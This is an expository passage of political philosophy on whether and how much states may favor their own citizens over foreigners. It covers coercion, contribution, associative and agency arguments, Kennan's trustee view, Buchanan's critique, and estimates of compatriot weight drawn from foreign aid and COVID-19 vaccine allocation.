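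Klosko agrees that cooperation matters but doubts that it leads directly to economic equality. If my neighbor helps me build a wall, I should probably help him with his, but he has no claim to half the difference between our salaries. Klosko therefore makes a less direct argument.

Klosko starts with public goods such as defense, law and order, and protection from disease. The state cannot easily exclude anyone in its territory from these goods, and one person's protection does not use up another's. They depend on widespread cooperation, so the state compels people to contribute. But people reasonably disagree about how to provide them, such as whether to have a draft, or whether to buy attack helicopters or long-range bombers. He concludes that everyone who has to contribute should have an equal say.

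That right must also be usable. Someone who works 16 hours a day has no time for politics, and someone who cannot read will struggle to follow it. The state must therefore ensure that contributors have an adequate income, some leisure and an education. It must also limit economic inequality, or at least the influence of money on elections. In his later book *Justice and Foreign Policy*, Blake gives a related argument based on the material conditions democracy requires. Caney (2015), in *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, argues that neither this argument nor the one from coercion shows that equality matters only within states.

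Klosko's argument might not support much redistribution. Once people have enough schooling, time and money to take part in politics, further spending on them needs another reason. For example, an expensive treatment for 10 elderly patients might add little to their political influence.

Klosko offers another reason, based on fairness. People have to contribute to a scheme only if its benefits are worth the burden of contributing, the benefits are indispensable to a satisfactory life, and both benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. Contributors should decide what counts as fair through fair procedures. Fairness could require more redistribution, but only of wealth that depends on the cooperation. If a country produces goods worth 1,000, and 700 of this depends on public order and other benefits that people provide together, the requirement applies only to the 700. Klosko admits that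 drawing this line would be extremely difficult, and he thinks Sangiovanni wrongly treats the whole economy as the product of cooperation.

### A nurse, an emigrant and a man turned back at sea

Three people want the treatment that the ministry may fund. One is a nurse from the Philippines who has worked in the country for 12 years and pays its taxes, but has never become a citizen. Another is a citizen who moved to Australia at 22 and now pays tax only there. The third is a man from Senegal who tried to enter the country to look for work, but its coastguard forced his boat to turn back.

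| Account | The nurse | The emigrant | The man turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason | Not yet a member | A member while he keeps his citizenship | Outside |
| Hurka | Included because of her work | Included because of any work he did before leaving | Outside, unless he has a shared history with the citizens |
| Blake | Included | Mostly outside | Disputed |
| Nagel | Depends on what authorship means | Mostly outside | Outside |
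| Sangiovanni | Included | Mostly outside | Outside |
| Klosko | Included, with a right to a say | Mostly outside | Outside |

The nurse creates a problem for Nagel because the state coerces her but doesn't let her vote. If only voters author the law, a state could avoid owing people justice by refusing them the vote. Seglow warns that the argument may be circular unless we can identify who authors the law without first asking who is a citizen. Klosko avoids this problem because, on his account, the nurse's contributions entitle her to a say. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections, but most countries do not.

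Mason's account seems to leave the nurse out, but it also gives the country a strong reason to let her become a citizen, since it would be odd to justify special duties by the value of living together as equals while keeping some people permanently unequal. *Foreign Nationals, Duties to Compatriots, and the Right to Work* (Michael, 2013) considers Mason's defence of citizenship alongside Goodin's theory in relation to foreigners' right to work in South Africa.

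Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, notes that Blake makes the simplifying assumption that a state's residents are all citizens and its citizens are all residents. This makes it easy to overlook the emigrant. The state coerces him very little, and he no longer helps to pay for its army. Having grown up there, he may owe the other contributors more than they owe him. Yet many people think his government should help him if he is imprisoned abroad. Mason can explain this more easily by appealing to equal membership, though it is strange that membership should matter so much when the state no longer controls most of the emigrant's life.

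The man on the boat is the hardest case for the coercion theories. Abizadeh argues that states coerce foreigners on a massive scale by keeping them out. Blake replies that different kinds of coercion need different kinds of justification. Abizadeh therefore looks for something about domestic coercion that could make equality relevant only there:

- It might have a greater effect on people's prospects. But people sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross borders, so border force affects their prospects profoundly too.
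- It might be distinctive because it works through a system of law, while governments deal with foreigners largely at their own discretion. But then a state would owe people less because it had coerced them lawlessly.
- It might matter because the laws of property and contract determine who gets what. But border controls do this too, by determining who may work where.

He also points to a logical gap in Blake's argument. Blake argues that coercion is enough to make inequality matter, but to exclude foreigners, Blake has to show that nothing else could.

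Nagel says of foreigners subject to immigration laws, "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required." Abizadeh calls this principle perverse, because it implies that a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by ruling by force without asking anyone to accept his rule. Nagel tries to avoid this result for colonial rule by saying that colonizers, in a sense, rule in the name of the colonized. Abizadeh answers that the problem remains for any ruler who relies on force alone.

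Abizadeh seems right that the state owes the man on the boat a justification, but being owed one may not entitle him to a share of the health budget. A landlord who locks me out of a building may owe me a reason, but he doesn't owe me a share of the tenants' repair fund. If the state has no good reason to keep the man out, perhaps it should let him in, and he would then be in the nurse's position. His poverty would still matter, because the worse his prospects at home, the better the state's reason for keeping him out has to be. Some states might be able to justify their borders only by also helping people like him where they live.

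### Debts to residents

If a company pollutes a village's well and then pays for clean water there before giving anything to charity, nobody accuses it of favoring the villagers. If the arguments from coercion or contribution are right, much of what a state spends at home is owed in a similar way. The ministry could give citizens no extra weight, setting k at 1, and still have a special reason to spend on the people it coerces or whose contributions it takes.

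These arguments don't give the ministry a prerogative, because it must pay what it owes even when it would prefer to be generous to someone else. They also don't permit it to prefer members, because the nurse's claim is as good as that of the citizen next door. Klosko says that the state must favor contributors, and that compatriots owe one another special treatment as participants in a scheme, "not qua fellow citizens". If military alliances such as NATO became essential to a country's security, its special duties would extend to people in the other member states. Those duties could extend further if people everywhere had to cooperate to contain a threat like global warming.

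Conversely, citizens who contribute nothing are outside the scheme. Klosko expects few such citizens and suggests that another principle might protect them. People with severe disabilities may have to rely on that principle, as with the mutual-benefit model.

Mason and Hurka argue that the relationship between fellow citizens gives them reasons to care more about one another. But Mason describes obligations, and Hurka compares national partiality with the care people *should* have for their families, so neither describes simply a permission. It is a further question whether the state takes on the duties citizens have to one another.

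None of these arguments settles the ministry's choice. Klosko postpones the comparison with duties to the global poor, and both Blake and Nagel think severely deprived people abroad have a serious claim on rich states. The 200 people who will die without the vaccine are certainly deprived. The 10 citizens will also die without their treatment, but arguments about coercion or public goods don't imply that one citizen's life should count as much as the lives of 20 foreigners.

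### Whether "my compatriot" is reason enough

The subtitle of a 2000 article by Christopher Wellman borrows Godwin's question of whether there is magic in the pronoun "my". Wellman doubts what he calls "associativism", the view that being my sister or my compatriot matters "independent of any more fundamental morally significant features of our relationship" (quoted in Seglow).

Wellman plausibly doubts that "she is my compatriot" can justify favoritism without further support. If it could, it would be hard to explain why "she is of my race" could not. Defenders of favoring compatriots have to point to something else about the relationship. Perhaps it is good for people, or perhaps inequality is more dangerous among people who live together, because the rich can use it to dominate their neighbors.

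This leaves Mason's theory largely intact, because he values citizenship for the equality and share in government it involves. Seglow similarly replies that many relationships are morally valuable because they are part of a flourishing life. But anyone who gives such an answer must accept it wherever the same features appear, and so cannot claim that citizens come first simply because they are ours. A theory that values citizenship for its equality offers a weaker defence of partiality among members in a state that denies half its citizens any real influence, and it may offer quite a strong one in a city that lets foreign residents vote.

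### Special duties within equality

In *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001), Scheffler examined what he called the distributive objection. Suppose that A and B are rich and form a relationship that gives them special duties to each other. C is poor and outside the relationship. C's claim on A's help is now weaker relative to B's, although C needs the help more. Scheffler thought that equality and loyalty were in genuine tension, and that people should look for a reasonable accommodation between them.

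Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, think Scheffler misidentifies where the conflict lies. They agree that people can value friendship for its own sake, not just for its good effects on the world. But something can be valuable for its own sake and still be valuable only under certain conditions. Friendship is valuable because it is part of a good human life. If everyone's life matters equally, one cannot defend a friendship on that ground while ignoring its effects on everyone else. A relationship therefore creates moral duties only if it meets certain moral constraints. Family ties that systematically oppressed women, for example, would to that extent fail to create such duties.

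On this view, special duties arise within a commitment to equality, so the two don't conflict as ideals, but particular duties can still conflict. A may have real duties to help B and to keep C from starving, and not enough money for both. In some cases A has to weigh one duty against the other, while in others C's claim prevents the special duty to B from arising at all. Abizadeh and Gilabert suggest that which of these happens may depend on whether the relationship is wrong in its basis or purpose, or only happens to conflict with other duties in the circumstances.

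Scheffler could answer that a condition for a duty is different from its source. A match needs oxygen to light, but striking is what lights it. Similarly, a friendship might create duties only if it is fair to outsiders, but the friendship would still be the source of those duties. Abizadeh and Gilabert regard part of this dispute as semantic. Their more important claim is that no one can end an argument about global poverty just by mentioning a special relationship.

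They don't say exactly how to weigh such duties, but they give more weight to a stronger bond, a more serious need or a wider gap in resources. They also consider whether A would be harming C or only failing to help, because special duties may limit the duty to help strangers but have no force against the duty not to harm them. By these standards, the bond among millions of citizens is a fairly weak reason to let 200 people die of a preventable disease.

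Valuing relationships also creates duties to people who lack them. If friendship and family are basic goods, everyone has some duty to help others get what they need to form such relationships. If citizenship is as valuable as Mason thinks, the same reasoning would give stateless people a claim to become citizens somewhere. A state that used the value of citizenship to justify turning them all away would undermine its own argument.

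## Whether a state can hold a prerogative of its own

The health ministry is not a citizen and has no compatriots. So even if Mason or Miller is right that citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners, we need a further argument to get from what citizens owe each other, or may do for each other, to how the ministry should spend its budget.

### What a ministry has to lose

Scheffler's prerogative exists to leave room for people's own projects and for the people they love. A ministry has a mandate and a budget, but no life of its own that impartial morality could take over. Its officials do have lives, so they may limit their working hours, but this prerogative does not cover how they spend public money on vaccines.

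Under Scheffler's formula, the ministry may fund the treatment at home only if the shortfall in lives saved is no more than M times what the ministry would sacrifice by funding the vaccinations instead. Saving 10 people instead of 200 leaves a shortfall of 190 lives. If the ministry would lose nothing by funding the vaccinations, no value of M permits that shortfall. If the deaths of the 10 citizens count as the ministry's own loss, an M of 19 is enough. So the size of M matters less than whether a state loses something when a citizen dies, as a father does when his child dies.

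McMahan doubts that the personal point of view justifies much partiality even for individuals. If caring more about some people were enough to justify putting them first, a racist could easily defend himself. Counting a person's objective interests as part of her point of view, whether or not she cares about them, wouldn't solve the problem. Parents usually benefit from having children, but this is at most a marginal part of why they should put their children first. People also don't usually think that self-interest creates duties. If a mother's duty to put her son first came from her own interests, she would owe it to herself, and he would only happen to benefit. McMahan thinks this view confuses what a reason is about with where it comes from. The mother's reason is about her son in particular, but it comes from their relationship.

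This means a state could have special duties to its citizens even if it has no point of view, because it can stand in a relationship to them without having feelings about them. But it could not then choose to ignore those duties, as it could choose not to use a prerogative. McMahan's argument also does not affect the permission to practise the piano instead of raising money for famine relief, which does seem to depend on having a life of one's own.

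### States as agents

*Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith 2015) argues that groups such as states and firms can have the same kinds of obligations as individuals, and that these are just as demanding. On this account, an agent needs only something that works like desires, something that works like beliefs, and a way of making decisions based on them. A group meets these conditions if its decision procedure differs from that of any one member, as a majority vote does. It is a moral agent if the procedure can take moral reasons into account. Collins and Lawford-Smith assume that states qualify.

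Some of the obligations they consider come from relationships worth valuing for their own sake. Australia and New Zealand, for example, were both British colonies and fought together in two world wars. People think each should help the other after a natural disaster, even if the United States could do it better. A group can also have such a relationship with its members. They suggest that if belonging to a nation or a church is valuable in itself, the group may be obliged to put its members' interests ahead of non-members'.

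If that is right, the ministry could owe its citizens priority directly, and nobody would need to explain how it took over the citizens' duties to one another. The argument still needs a reason to think that the relationship is valuable, which Miller and Mason tried to provide. The argument would also give the ministry an obligation rather than a prerogative.

The same article also describes something closer to a prerogative. Some ends are so important to an agent that they underpin most of its other plans. Being a devoted parent may be such an end for a person, and worship is one for a church. Collins and Lawford-Smith call these constitutive ends and hold that morality may not override permissible ones. A state might then say that looking after its citizens is its constitutive end, and that it need not give this up for foreigners.

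But a state that funded one vaccination campaign could still look after its citizens, just as a parent who misses one school play can still be devoted. The condition that the end must be permissible also matters, because critics of compatriot partiality deny that a state may pursue its citizens' welfare no matter how much needier people lose as a result.

Another question is who suffers when a state gives something up. Collins and Lawford-Smith accept that groups have no conscious experience, so a state would not feel despair at losing its purpose. They answer that its members would, as football fans would if their club changed its fundamental aims. This is plausible, but it makes the loss the members' own. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, imagines five teenagers who do odd jobs together and let a bookcase slide onto a child's foot. They could sell the group's lawnmowers to pay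 the medical bill, but they would then have to save for new ones or turn down work. Either way, the burden falls on the teenagers. When a state makes a sacrifice, its people likewise bear the burden, so a permission to avoid the sacrifice should presumably depend on how much it would burden them.

Even if a state had a point of view of its own, Scheffler's prerogative would let it neglect its citizens as well as foreigners. Just as a pianist may practise when she could be helping her friends, a state with a passion for space travel could let both groups of patients die to put someone on the moon. Defenders of compatriot partiality want the state to serve its citizens, so it is odd to start from the state's own interests. In a related discussion, *The Personality of Public Authorities*, Oza asks under what conditions, if any, part of a state may legitimately be a group agent.

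The state's agency can therefore support a duty to its citizens, if the relationship is valuable enough. It doesn't give the state a prerogative.

### Handing duties to the state

Perhaps the state gets its duties from its citizens. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, imagine a poor community of 100 people in which an earthquake leaves 10 homeless. None of the others can help much alone. Together, however, they can set up a board that asks some of them to bake bread and others to take in victims. One of them, Tui, can discharge her duty to help by doing four things:

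1. She does what she reasonably can to bring about a group able to help.
2. She wills that the group help on her behalf.
3. She communicates this to the group.
4. She does what she reasonably can to reach a justified belief that the group will in fact help.

The good of helping the victims gave Tui a duty, and it gives the board one too. The board does not literally take over her duty, because it can do more than she could. She could not have housed 10 people, so she had no duty to. The board then assigns tasks, and those who receive them have a duty to use them to see that the victims are helped. A baker may also have to encourage the others, or even do their share if they fail.

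In a democracy, a citizen can express her will by voting, protesting or signing petitions. If citizens owe one another medical care, they can use these means to give the ministry a duty to provide it.

The same process works for duties to foreigners. Collins and Lawford-Smith's examples include fair trade and protecting human rights around the world. The ministry may therefore receive a duty to the 10 patients and another to the 200, and the transfer doesn't determine which should prevail. Collins and Lawford-Smith also allow that a state can acquire duties that nobody transferred to it, because it has signed a contract or done harm, or perhaps just because it can help. So a state might owe foreigners something even if its population cared nothing for them.

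Some duties can't be transferred. If my friend's father dies, I can't discharge my duty to comfort her by hiring someone. States have similar duties. Only Australia could apologize for having taken Aboriginal children from their families. If the duty among compatriots were like the duty to comfort a friend, citizens couldn't hand it to a ministry. Medical care seems more like bread after an earthquake, since the patient mainly needs the treatment. But if it doesn't matter who provides it, the duty looks like one of Goodin's general duties, which a state happens to be well placed to carry out. Miller could reply that it matters that the nation provides the care, just as it mattered that Australia apologized. Since a state acts through its members, a national health service could then count as a way for compatriots to look after one another.

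So this route can give the ministry a duty to its citizens, provided they already had duties to one another, but it gives the ministry no freedom to choose between them and foreigners.

### Handing over permissions

Collins and Lawford-Smith explain only how citizens can pass on duties, and their explanation doesn't easily extend to permissions. The good that justifies Tui's duty can also justify the board's. But a permission of Scheffler's kind is justified by the burden its holder would otherwise bear. For example, if a court excuses a woman from jury service because she is ill, she can't pass the excuse to her healthy neighbor.

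A person can ask someone else to act on a permission for her. If I may leave my savings to my daughter instead of a famine charity, my solicitor may carry out my instructions. The solicitor needs no prerogative of her own because she is using mine. Perhaps a government ministry is in the same position, acting for millions of clients at once.

But my permission to favor my daughter doesn't entitle my solicitor to favor someone else's daughter. Suppose that either programme would cost $30 million, and 30 million taxpayers pay $1 each. The 10 patients are strangers to almost all of the taxpayers, who pay the same dollar whichever programme the ministry chooses. Only the patients and those close to them lose something if the money goes abroad. A patient who already owned a dose of the medicine could surely keep it, even if giving it up would save 20 strangers. But that permission doesn't give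 the patient a claim to medicine that the ministry has yet to buy.

The argument is stronger if we think of the ministry as running an insurance scheme. Before anyone falls ill, each taxpayer has a 1 in 3 million chance of being among the 10, assuming equal risk. She can spend her dollar on protecting herself against that risk or on the vaccination campaign, where it would save 1/150,000 of a life on average, 20 times the expected benefit. Many people would say she may still spend it on her own safety, as she may buy a smoke alarm. If so, it is hard to see why 30 million people should not be permitted to do this together and have the ministry run the scheme.

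This version gives the ministry a real permission to act on, but the permission belongs to the taxpayers. Like the mutual-benefit model, it also has difficulty with the case of people who have been ill since birth.

Pooling the money doesn't strengthen the permission. Each taxpayer has to justify preferring her own safety to 20 times as much good abroad, and the ministry has to justify the same ratio for all of them. Many weak ties also don't add up to a strong one. Suppose each citizen may give a compatriot's interests 1% more weight than a foreigner's. If their state could add these extra weights together, India could be thousands of times more partial than Iceland simply because it has more people. A more sensible rule would let the state use the same 1%, so that k is 1.01, far below the 20 the ministry needs.

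Pooling can even take a permission away. Suppose that a clinic abroad would save 200 people but needs $30 million to open, and any less would be useless. If too few others will give, one citizen's dollar makes no difference, so she may keep it, whatever M is. It doesn't follow that all 30 million citizens may together keep the money.

The limits on what citizens must do could limit what their state must do in one way. In their 2015 article, Collins and Lawford-Smith consider someone who has already given charity all the money that morality can demand of her, and whose government then taxes her for foreign aid. For the sake of argument, they grant that a group may not push its members past such a limit. If every member had reached it, the group would have no obligation to help, or an excuse for not helping. But they deny that private obligations always come first. A promise to meet a friend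 for lunch, for example, should give way to a much more important obligation of the state. A government that appealed to this limit would also need to show that its citizens had reached it, and most taxpayers in rich countries probably haven't.

### Citizens who would rather help foreigners

Suppose that 12 million of the 30 million taxpayers want their dollar to go to the vaccinations. For duties, Collins and Lawford-Smith answer this kind of case with the example of a man who doubts climate change and pays a petrol tax only because he fears punishment. He has not transferred his duty to the state, since he never willed that it act for him. But if the state does enough about the climate, he has nothing left to do. The state has "dissolved" his duty, though he gets no credit for discharging it.

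A permission can't work like this, because if a woman has no wish to put herself or her compatriots first, the ministry can't claim to be using her permission when it spends her money that way. On Scheffler's view, anyone who wants to make a sacrifice may always do so. The ministry could respect both groups by spending $18 million on the treatment and $12 million on the vaccinations, which at the same rates would save 6 people at home and 80 abroad.

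The four patients who went untreated would probably object. If they had a right to the treatment, they would have a good case, but then the 12 million would have a duty to pay for it and could not opt out.

A majority vote gives the ministry authority to carry out a policy, but it does not show that the policy is morally permissible. Citizens often have to accept decisions they voted against, but a majority could just as well vote for the vaccinations, and the minority would then have to pay for them.

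At best, then, the ministry acts on the permissions of citizens who want it to, so the prerogative belongs to those citizens and not to the state.

### Other people's money

The American diplomat George Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*, offered a different reason for putting citizens first. "Government is an agent, not a principal," he wrote, meaning that it acts on behalf of others rather than for itself. In Kennan's view, a government must serve the interests of the society it represents, not the moral impulses of some of its members. He compared it to an attorney with a client or a doctor with a patient. The interests he meant were military security, the integrity of the country's political life and the well-being of its people. He thought a government needs no moral justification for pursuing these, and that looking after them properly would leave the United States little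 energy for anything else.

Much of this is sensible. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance may not give it to a famine charity, however good the charity is, though she could give away her own savings. An official in the health ministry is in the same position. If she secretly diverts the treatment budget to vaccinations, the public can object that the money wasn't hers. But this restriction is the opposite of a prerogative, because it takes away a freedom she would have had with her own money.

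The comparison with an attorney also works against Kennan. If a client tells his attorney to give half his fortune to a hospital in Malawi, she may advise against it, but she shouldn't refuse just because it would leave him poorer. Kennan says that a government should not insert itself into the consciences of those it represents. That seems a reason to carry out their generous wishes, at least when they clearly agree on them. His better point is that they often don't agree. He complained that Washington's moral protests frequently reflected pressure from influential minorities with a special interest in the country being criticized, and that Washington condemned in its opponents what it tolerated in its friends.

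Kennan also treats citizens' concern for foreigners mainly as an impulse, although some of it may be a response to what they owe. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance has to pay the child's debts from it. Similarly, if citizens have duties to people abroad, as Collins and Lawford-Smith think, a government that carries out those duties is meeting its citizens' obligations, not being generous with their money. So the trustee argument can't show that citizens owe foreigners little, because how much a trustee may withhold depends on what the beneficiaries already owe.

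An agent can't acquire a right to do wrong from her principal either. Kennan recognized such limits. He said a government loses its immunity from moral reproach if it pursues an extravagant idea of its own security or refuses to treat other countries' security needs as equally legitimate. He denied that he wanted an amoral foreign policy, and thought the best opportunities for moral conduct lay mostly in avoiding bad actions.

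People often make a cruder version of the argument about foreign aid, saying that voters who support it are being generous with other people's money. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Slightly Against The "Other People's Money" Argument Against Aid* points out that a voter who supports a $100 tax for aid will pay the $100 too. It adds that the objection might survive in another form, because supporters could be using the government to multiply their own contribution. They are, since people who voted against the tax also have to pay it. But people who vote for hospitals at home do the same to anyone who would rather spend the money on something else.

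The trustee argument mainly limits what officials may do on their own initiative. Under this argument, the state has a duty to put its citizens first only if the terms of the trust require it, and voters or a parliament can usually change those terms.

### Buchanan on states that exist for their members

Someone might reply that the terms are fixed because a state exists to serve its members. Allen Buchanan calls this the view of the state as a "discretionary association" for its members' mutual advantage. He rejects it in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* and in *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*. In the latter, he asks whether a war to stop atrocities abroad can be legitimate toward the citizens of the state that fights it when their own rights and interests don't require the war.

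Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, sets out Buchanan's argument roughly as follows:

1. If the state is a discretionary association, it must aim only at its own citizens' interests.
2. States sometimes have a moral duty to intervene, for instance to stop a genocide.
3. A state with such a duty must sometimes aim at foreigners' interests.
4. So the state is not a discretionary association.

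Buchanan considers two versions of the view. In the simpler one, a state must always do what is best for its citizens, and in the democratic one, it must do what they vote for. He argues that both have the unacceptable consequence that every state in the world could consistently refuse to stop atrocities abroad without acting illegitimately, as long as refusing was in its citizens' interests or they had voted for it.

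The democratic version closely resembles a prerogative, since it leaves citizens free to help foreigners or not. Scheffler's prerogative is limited, though, because however large M is, a big enough shortfall will exceed M times a small sacrifice. Someone who claimed only a limited prerogative for voters could therefore agree with Buchanan that voters may not ignore a genocide they could stop with little sacrifice.

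Arvan defends discretionary associations in a similar way, by denying the first premise. He argues that neither John Locke nor John Rawls, whom Buchanan treats as holding the view, thinks a state should serve only its members. For Locke, everyone has a natural duty to preserve the rights of humankind, and people who form a state to protect themselves still have that duty. Rawls, as Arvan reads him, requires a state to justify itself to its own members by meeting principles of domestic justice, and to everyone else by promoting basic human rights. On both theories, a state must first fulfill its duties to everyone and may then advance its members' interests.

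This seems right about Locke and Rawls, but it concedes most of what Buchanan wanted. If a government exists for its members only within limits set by its duties to everyone, it can't refuse to help foreigners by saying that it exists for its members. Arvan does make a fair point against Buchanan's own theory. On that theory, political power is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of the people under it, by means that respect those rights. Citizens can demand more than this from their state, such as a fair distribution of wealth, and Arvan thinks Buchanan can't explain why. Buchanan could answer that these conditions only determine when a state may rule, and that a state which meets them may still owe its citizens much more.

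Arvan quotes Locke's remark that charity gives a person in extreme want a title to another's "plenty". If Locke is right, officials who send some of a rich country's surplus abroad may be giving the recipients something they already had a claim to, and Kennan's trustee could hardly object. It is harder to say whether the ministry has any surplus while 10 of its own citizens are dying.

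## How much weight governments give to foreigners

A government that favors its own citizens has to decide by how much. If k is the compatriot weight, it should keep a resource at home when

k × (chance of success at home) × (value at home) ≥ (chance of success abroad) × (value abroad).

If the chances are 0.9 at home and 0.6 abroad, as in the two-state example, and the foreigner's need is twice as grave, the left side is k × 0.9 and the right side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. An impartial state, with k at 1, sends the resource abroad. A state keeps the resource at home if k is at least 1.2 / 0.9, or about 1.33.

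Goodin's account sets k at 1, at least until everyone has what general duties require. Associative theorists accept a k above 1 but rarely say how far above. Ferguson and Caplan, for example, defended a "limited nationalism" in the debate over COVID-19 vaccines. *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* reports their view that duties to everyone do not automatically outweigh duties to one's own community. That view is compatible with a k of 1.1 or 1,000.

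A government's decisions are not enough to work out k, because they depend both on how much officials care about foreigners and on how well they expect the help to work. If a state keeps the resource in the example, an observer who knows the chances can infer that k is at least 1.33. But if the officials think help abroad has only a 0.4 chance of working, the right side falls to 0.8, and even an impartial state would keep the resource. A survey can avoid this problem by stipulating the outcomes, as researchers have done with language models, but officials setting a national budget have to estimate them.

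### Foreign aid

In *Why World Redistribution Fails* (2002; later version 2005), Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki tried to calculate from American aid how much weight the United States gives to foreigners. They first asked how much a government would redistribute if it counted everyone equally. In their model, a government sets a flat income tax and pays everyone the same grant, knowing that people work less when taxes are high. They simulated 118 countries with about 93% of the world's population.

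When each country redistributes only among its own people, world inequality hardly changes. The Gini coefficient for consumption, which is 0 if everyone consumes the same amount and 1 if one person consumes everything, falls from 0.695 without taxes to 0.689 with them. A single world tax of 62%, with a grant of $3,112 to every person, would cut it to 0.25. Americans would send abroad an average of $16,432 each, and their average consumption would fall by almost half. These results already account for the tax's disincentives, which would cut average working time worldwide by more than half. So disincentives can't explain why rich countries give so little. In 1998 the United States gave $33 per American in foreign aid, or 0.10% of its national product, the smallest share among 21 donor countries.

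Kopczuk and colleagues then asked what weight on foreigners would make American policy optimal. A government that is spending its money well gets the same benefit from its last dollar wherever it spends it, so, after an adjustment for the cost of living,

benefit of a dollar at home = (share of aid that arrives) × (weight on foreigners) × (benefit of a dollar abroad).

A dollar does far more good in a poor country, so the product of the share and the weight must be very small. The table gives this product for four countries and two ways to interpret it. One assumes that no aid is wasted, and the other that Americans value foreigners as much as they value other Americans.

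| Country | Implied weight | k, if all aid arrives | Share of aid that arrives, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.82 | 1.2 | 82% |
| Poland | 0.08 | 12 | 8% |
| India | 0.0035 | about 290 | 0.35% |
| Ethiopia | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

The average weight for all foreigners is 0.16, which means a k of about 6 if no aid is wasted. If 5% of aid reached people in Ethiopia, their weight would be 0.01 and k would be 100.

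Kopczuk and colleagues named the two explanations after the singer Bono and the US Treasury secretary Paul O'Neill, who toured Africa together in May 2002. Bono wanted more aid, while O'Neill argued that much past aid had achieved little because of waste and corruption. The model can't show which of them was right about American motives.

The method assigns lower weights to poorer countries because a dollar does more good there, so only a lower weight can make it optimal to withhold it. The lower weight for Ethiopians therefore doesn't show that Americans care less about them than about Indians. The figures in the table also come from the simulation in which no money crosses borders, so a moderate increase in American aid would probably not change them much.

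The implied weights also depend on how much priority the model gives to people who are badly off, whatever their nationality. The weight on Indians rises to 0.0235 (a k of about 43) if that priority is much lower than in the main version, and falls to 0.0001 (a k of 10,000) if it is much higher. So the estimate supports a k far above 1 for the poorest countries, if aid works at all well, but no particular figure. The model also leaves out any effect of aid on later growth and assumes donors can't target the poorest people in a country. If aid could reach them directly, the implied weights would be even lower.

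Some aid may have little to do with concern for foreigners. Kopczuk and colleagues cite a study by Alesina and Dollar, who found that political and strategic considerations influenced where aid went much more than economic need did. A government that pays for a friendly vote at the United Nations may give a lot of aid and still have a very high k.

All of this describes the late 1990s. The United States later spent heavily on HIV treatment abroad, and in 2025 it cut much of its aid, so the table doesn't measure present policy.

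The theories differ in whether they could accept a k in the hundreds or thousands. Goodin's could accept such a low level of aid only if almost all of it were wasted. It is hard to believe that only one dollar in 2,000 does any good, since a donor can check whether vaccines have arrived at a clinic. Goodin would more likely conclude that the United States was failing in its duties, which fits his view that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong. Blake and Nagel would also have trouble accepting such a k, because they recognize claims of severely deprived people abroad. Miller's weaker duties to give aid are compatible with much of what the table shows, but a k of 2,000 would leave almost nothing of his global minimum of basic rights. Kennan could accept any of these numbers, because he thought national interests needed no moral justification.

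### Vaccine doses

Vaccines are a cleaner test than aid in general, because a dose protects people about equally well in any country if it reaches them in good condition. Their need for it varies more. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one dose in 50,000 prevents a death among healthy 25-year-olds at home, and one in 500 does so among 75-year-olds abroad. A government can justify giving its doses to the 25-year-olds only if its k is at least 100.

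During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries ordered vaccines early and in large amounts. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) cites a Bloomberg report from December 2020 that Canada had reserved more doses per person than any other country. But these orders are weak evidence about k, because governments placed many of them before they knew which vaccines would work. If five candidates each have an independent 50% chance of success, a country that orders only one has a 50% chance of getting no working vaccine. If it orders all five, the risk falls to about 3%. Whether a government keeps its spare doses after several vaccines succeed is much better evidence about k.

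Some defences of national priority in the pandemic were very modest. *EU's Ordering of COVID-19 Vaccine Doses* (2021) argued that the European Union did not have to accept 100,000 more deaths at home in order to prevent 100,000 elsewhere. Even an impartial government could accept this, since the same number of people would die either way. National priority conflicts with impartiality when the doses would save more people abroad than at home.

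Emanuel, Buchanan, Wellman and nine colleagues (2021) proposed a limit for such cases, which they call "fair priority for residents". Under this proposal, a government may keep only as many doses as it needs to keep its residents' deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season, and only while it also takes reasonable public health measures. Beyond that point, it has to do its part in sharing doses. They chose influenza because societies already accept that risk without emergency measures such as severe lockdowns.

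Emanuel and colleagues reject four reasons for a country to keep extra vaccine doses: that it developed the vaccine, that its taxpayers funded the research and purchases, that it wants to end the remaining economic and social burdens, and that its own public health measures have failed. Someone who bases special duties on contributions, as Klosko does, might dispute the point about taxpayers. But a country could repay its taxpayers by selling its spare doses at a fair price, so their contribution doesn't obviously entitle them to the doses themselves.

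The proposal protects residents, not citizens, so the Filipino nurse would have priority in the country where she works, and the emigrant in Australia would have to rely on Australia. It is less clear whether governments are permitted or required to give this priority. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), Fabre, one of the 12, says that governments are "morally allowed" to keep the doses. The article's abstract says that they "should" put their own country first when this is necessary to reduce deaths. On Fabre's wording, a government could give its doses away while its hospitals were still full.

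No single k matches the proposal. Suppose that 100,000 doses would prevent 20 deaths at home or 400 abroad. If deaths at home are still slightly above the influenza level, the government may keep every dose, as a k of 20 or more would allow. If deaths fall slightly below that level a week later, it has to share. An associative theory can't easily explain this sudden change, because the value of living together under one state is the same as it was a week earlier. The best defence of the proposal is probably practical, since other countries can check a death rate more easily than the weight a government gives to foreigners. The proposal also has the odd result that a society used to many influenza deaths would have to share sooner than a more cautious one.

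Miller and Mason could accept this kind of priority, since both think members may come first within limits. Goodin could accept less of it, because many governments in 2021 could not get vaccines for the people in their charge. Even if deaths at home were still above the influenza level, a rich state that kept doses for healthy young adults would be acting as if everyone had a government able to protect them, when it knew that many did not.

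COVID-19 vaccines are no longer scarce, but the proposal remains relevant to other emergencies. *Stockpiling Basic Medical Equipment for Public Health Emergencies* suggests applying it to medical stockpiles, as a middle position between prioritizing fellow citizens and Hassoun's view that nationality is ethically irrelevant.

### Carbon emissions

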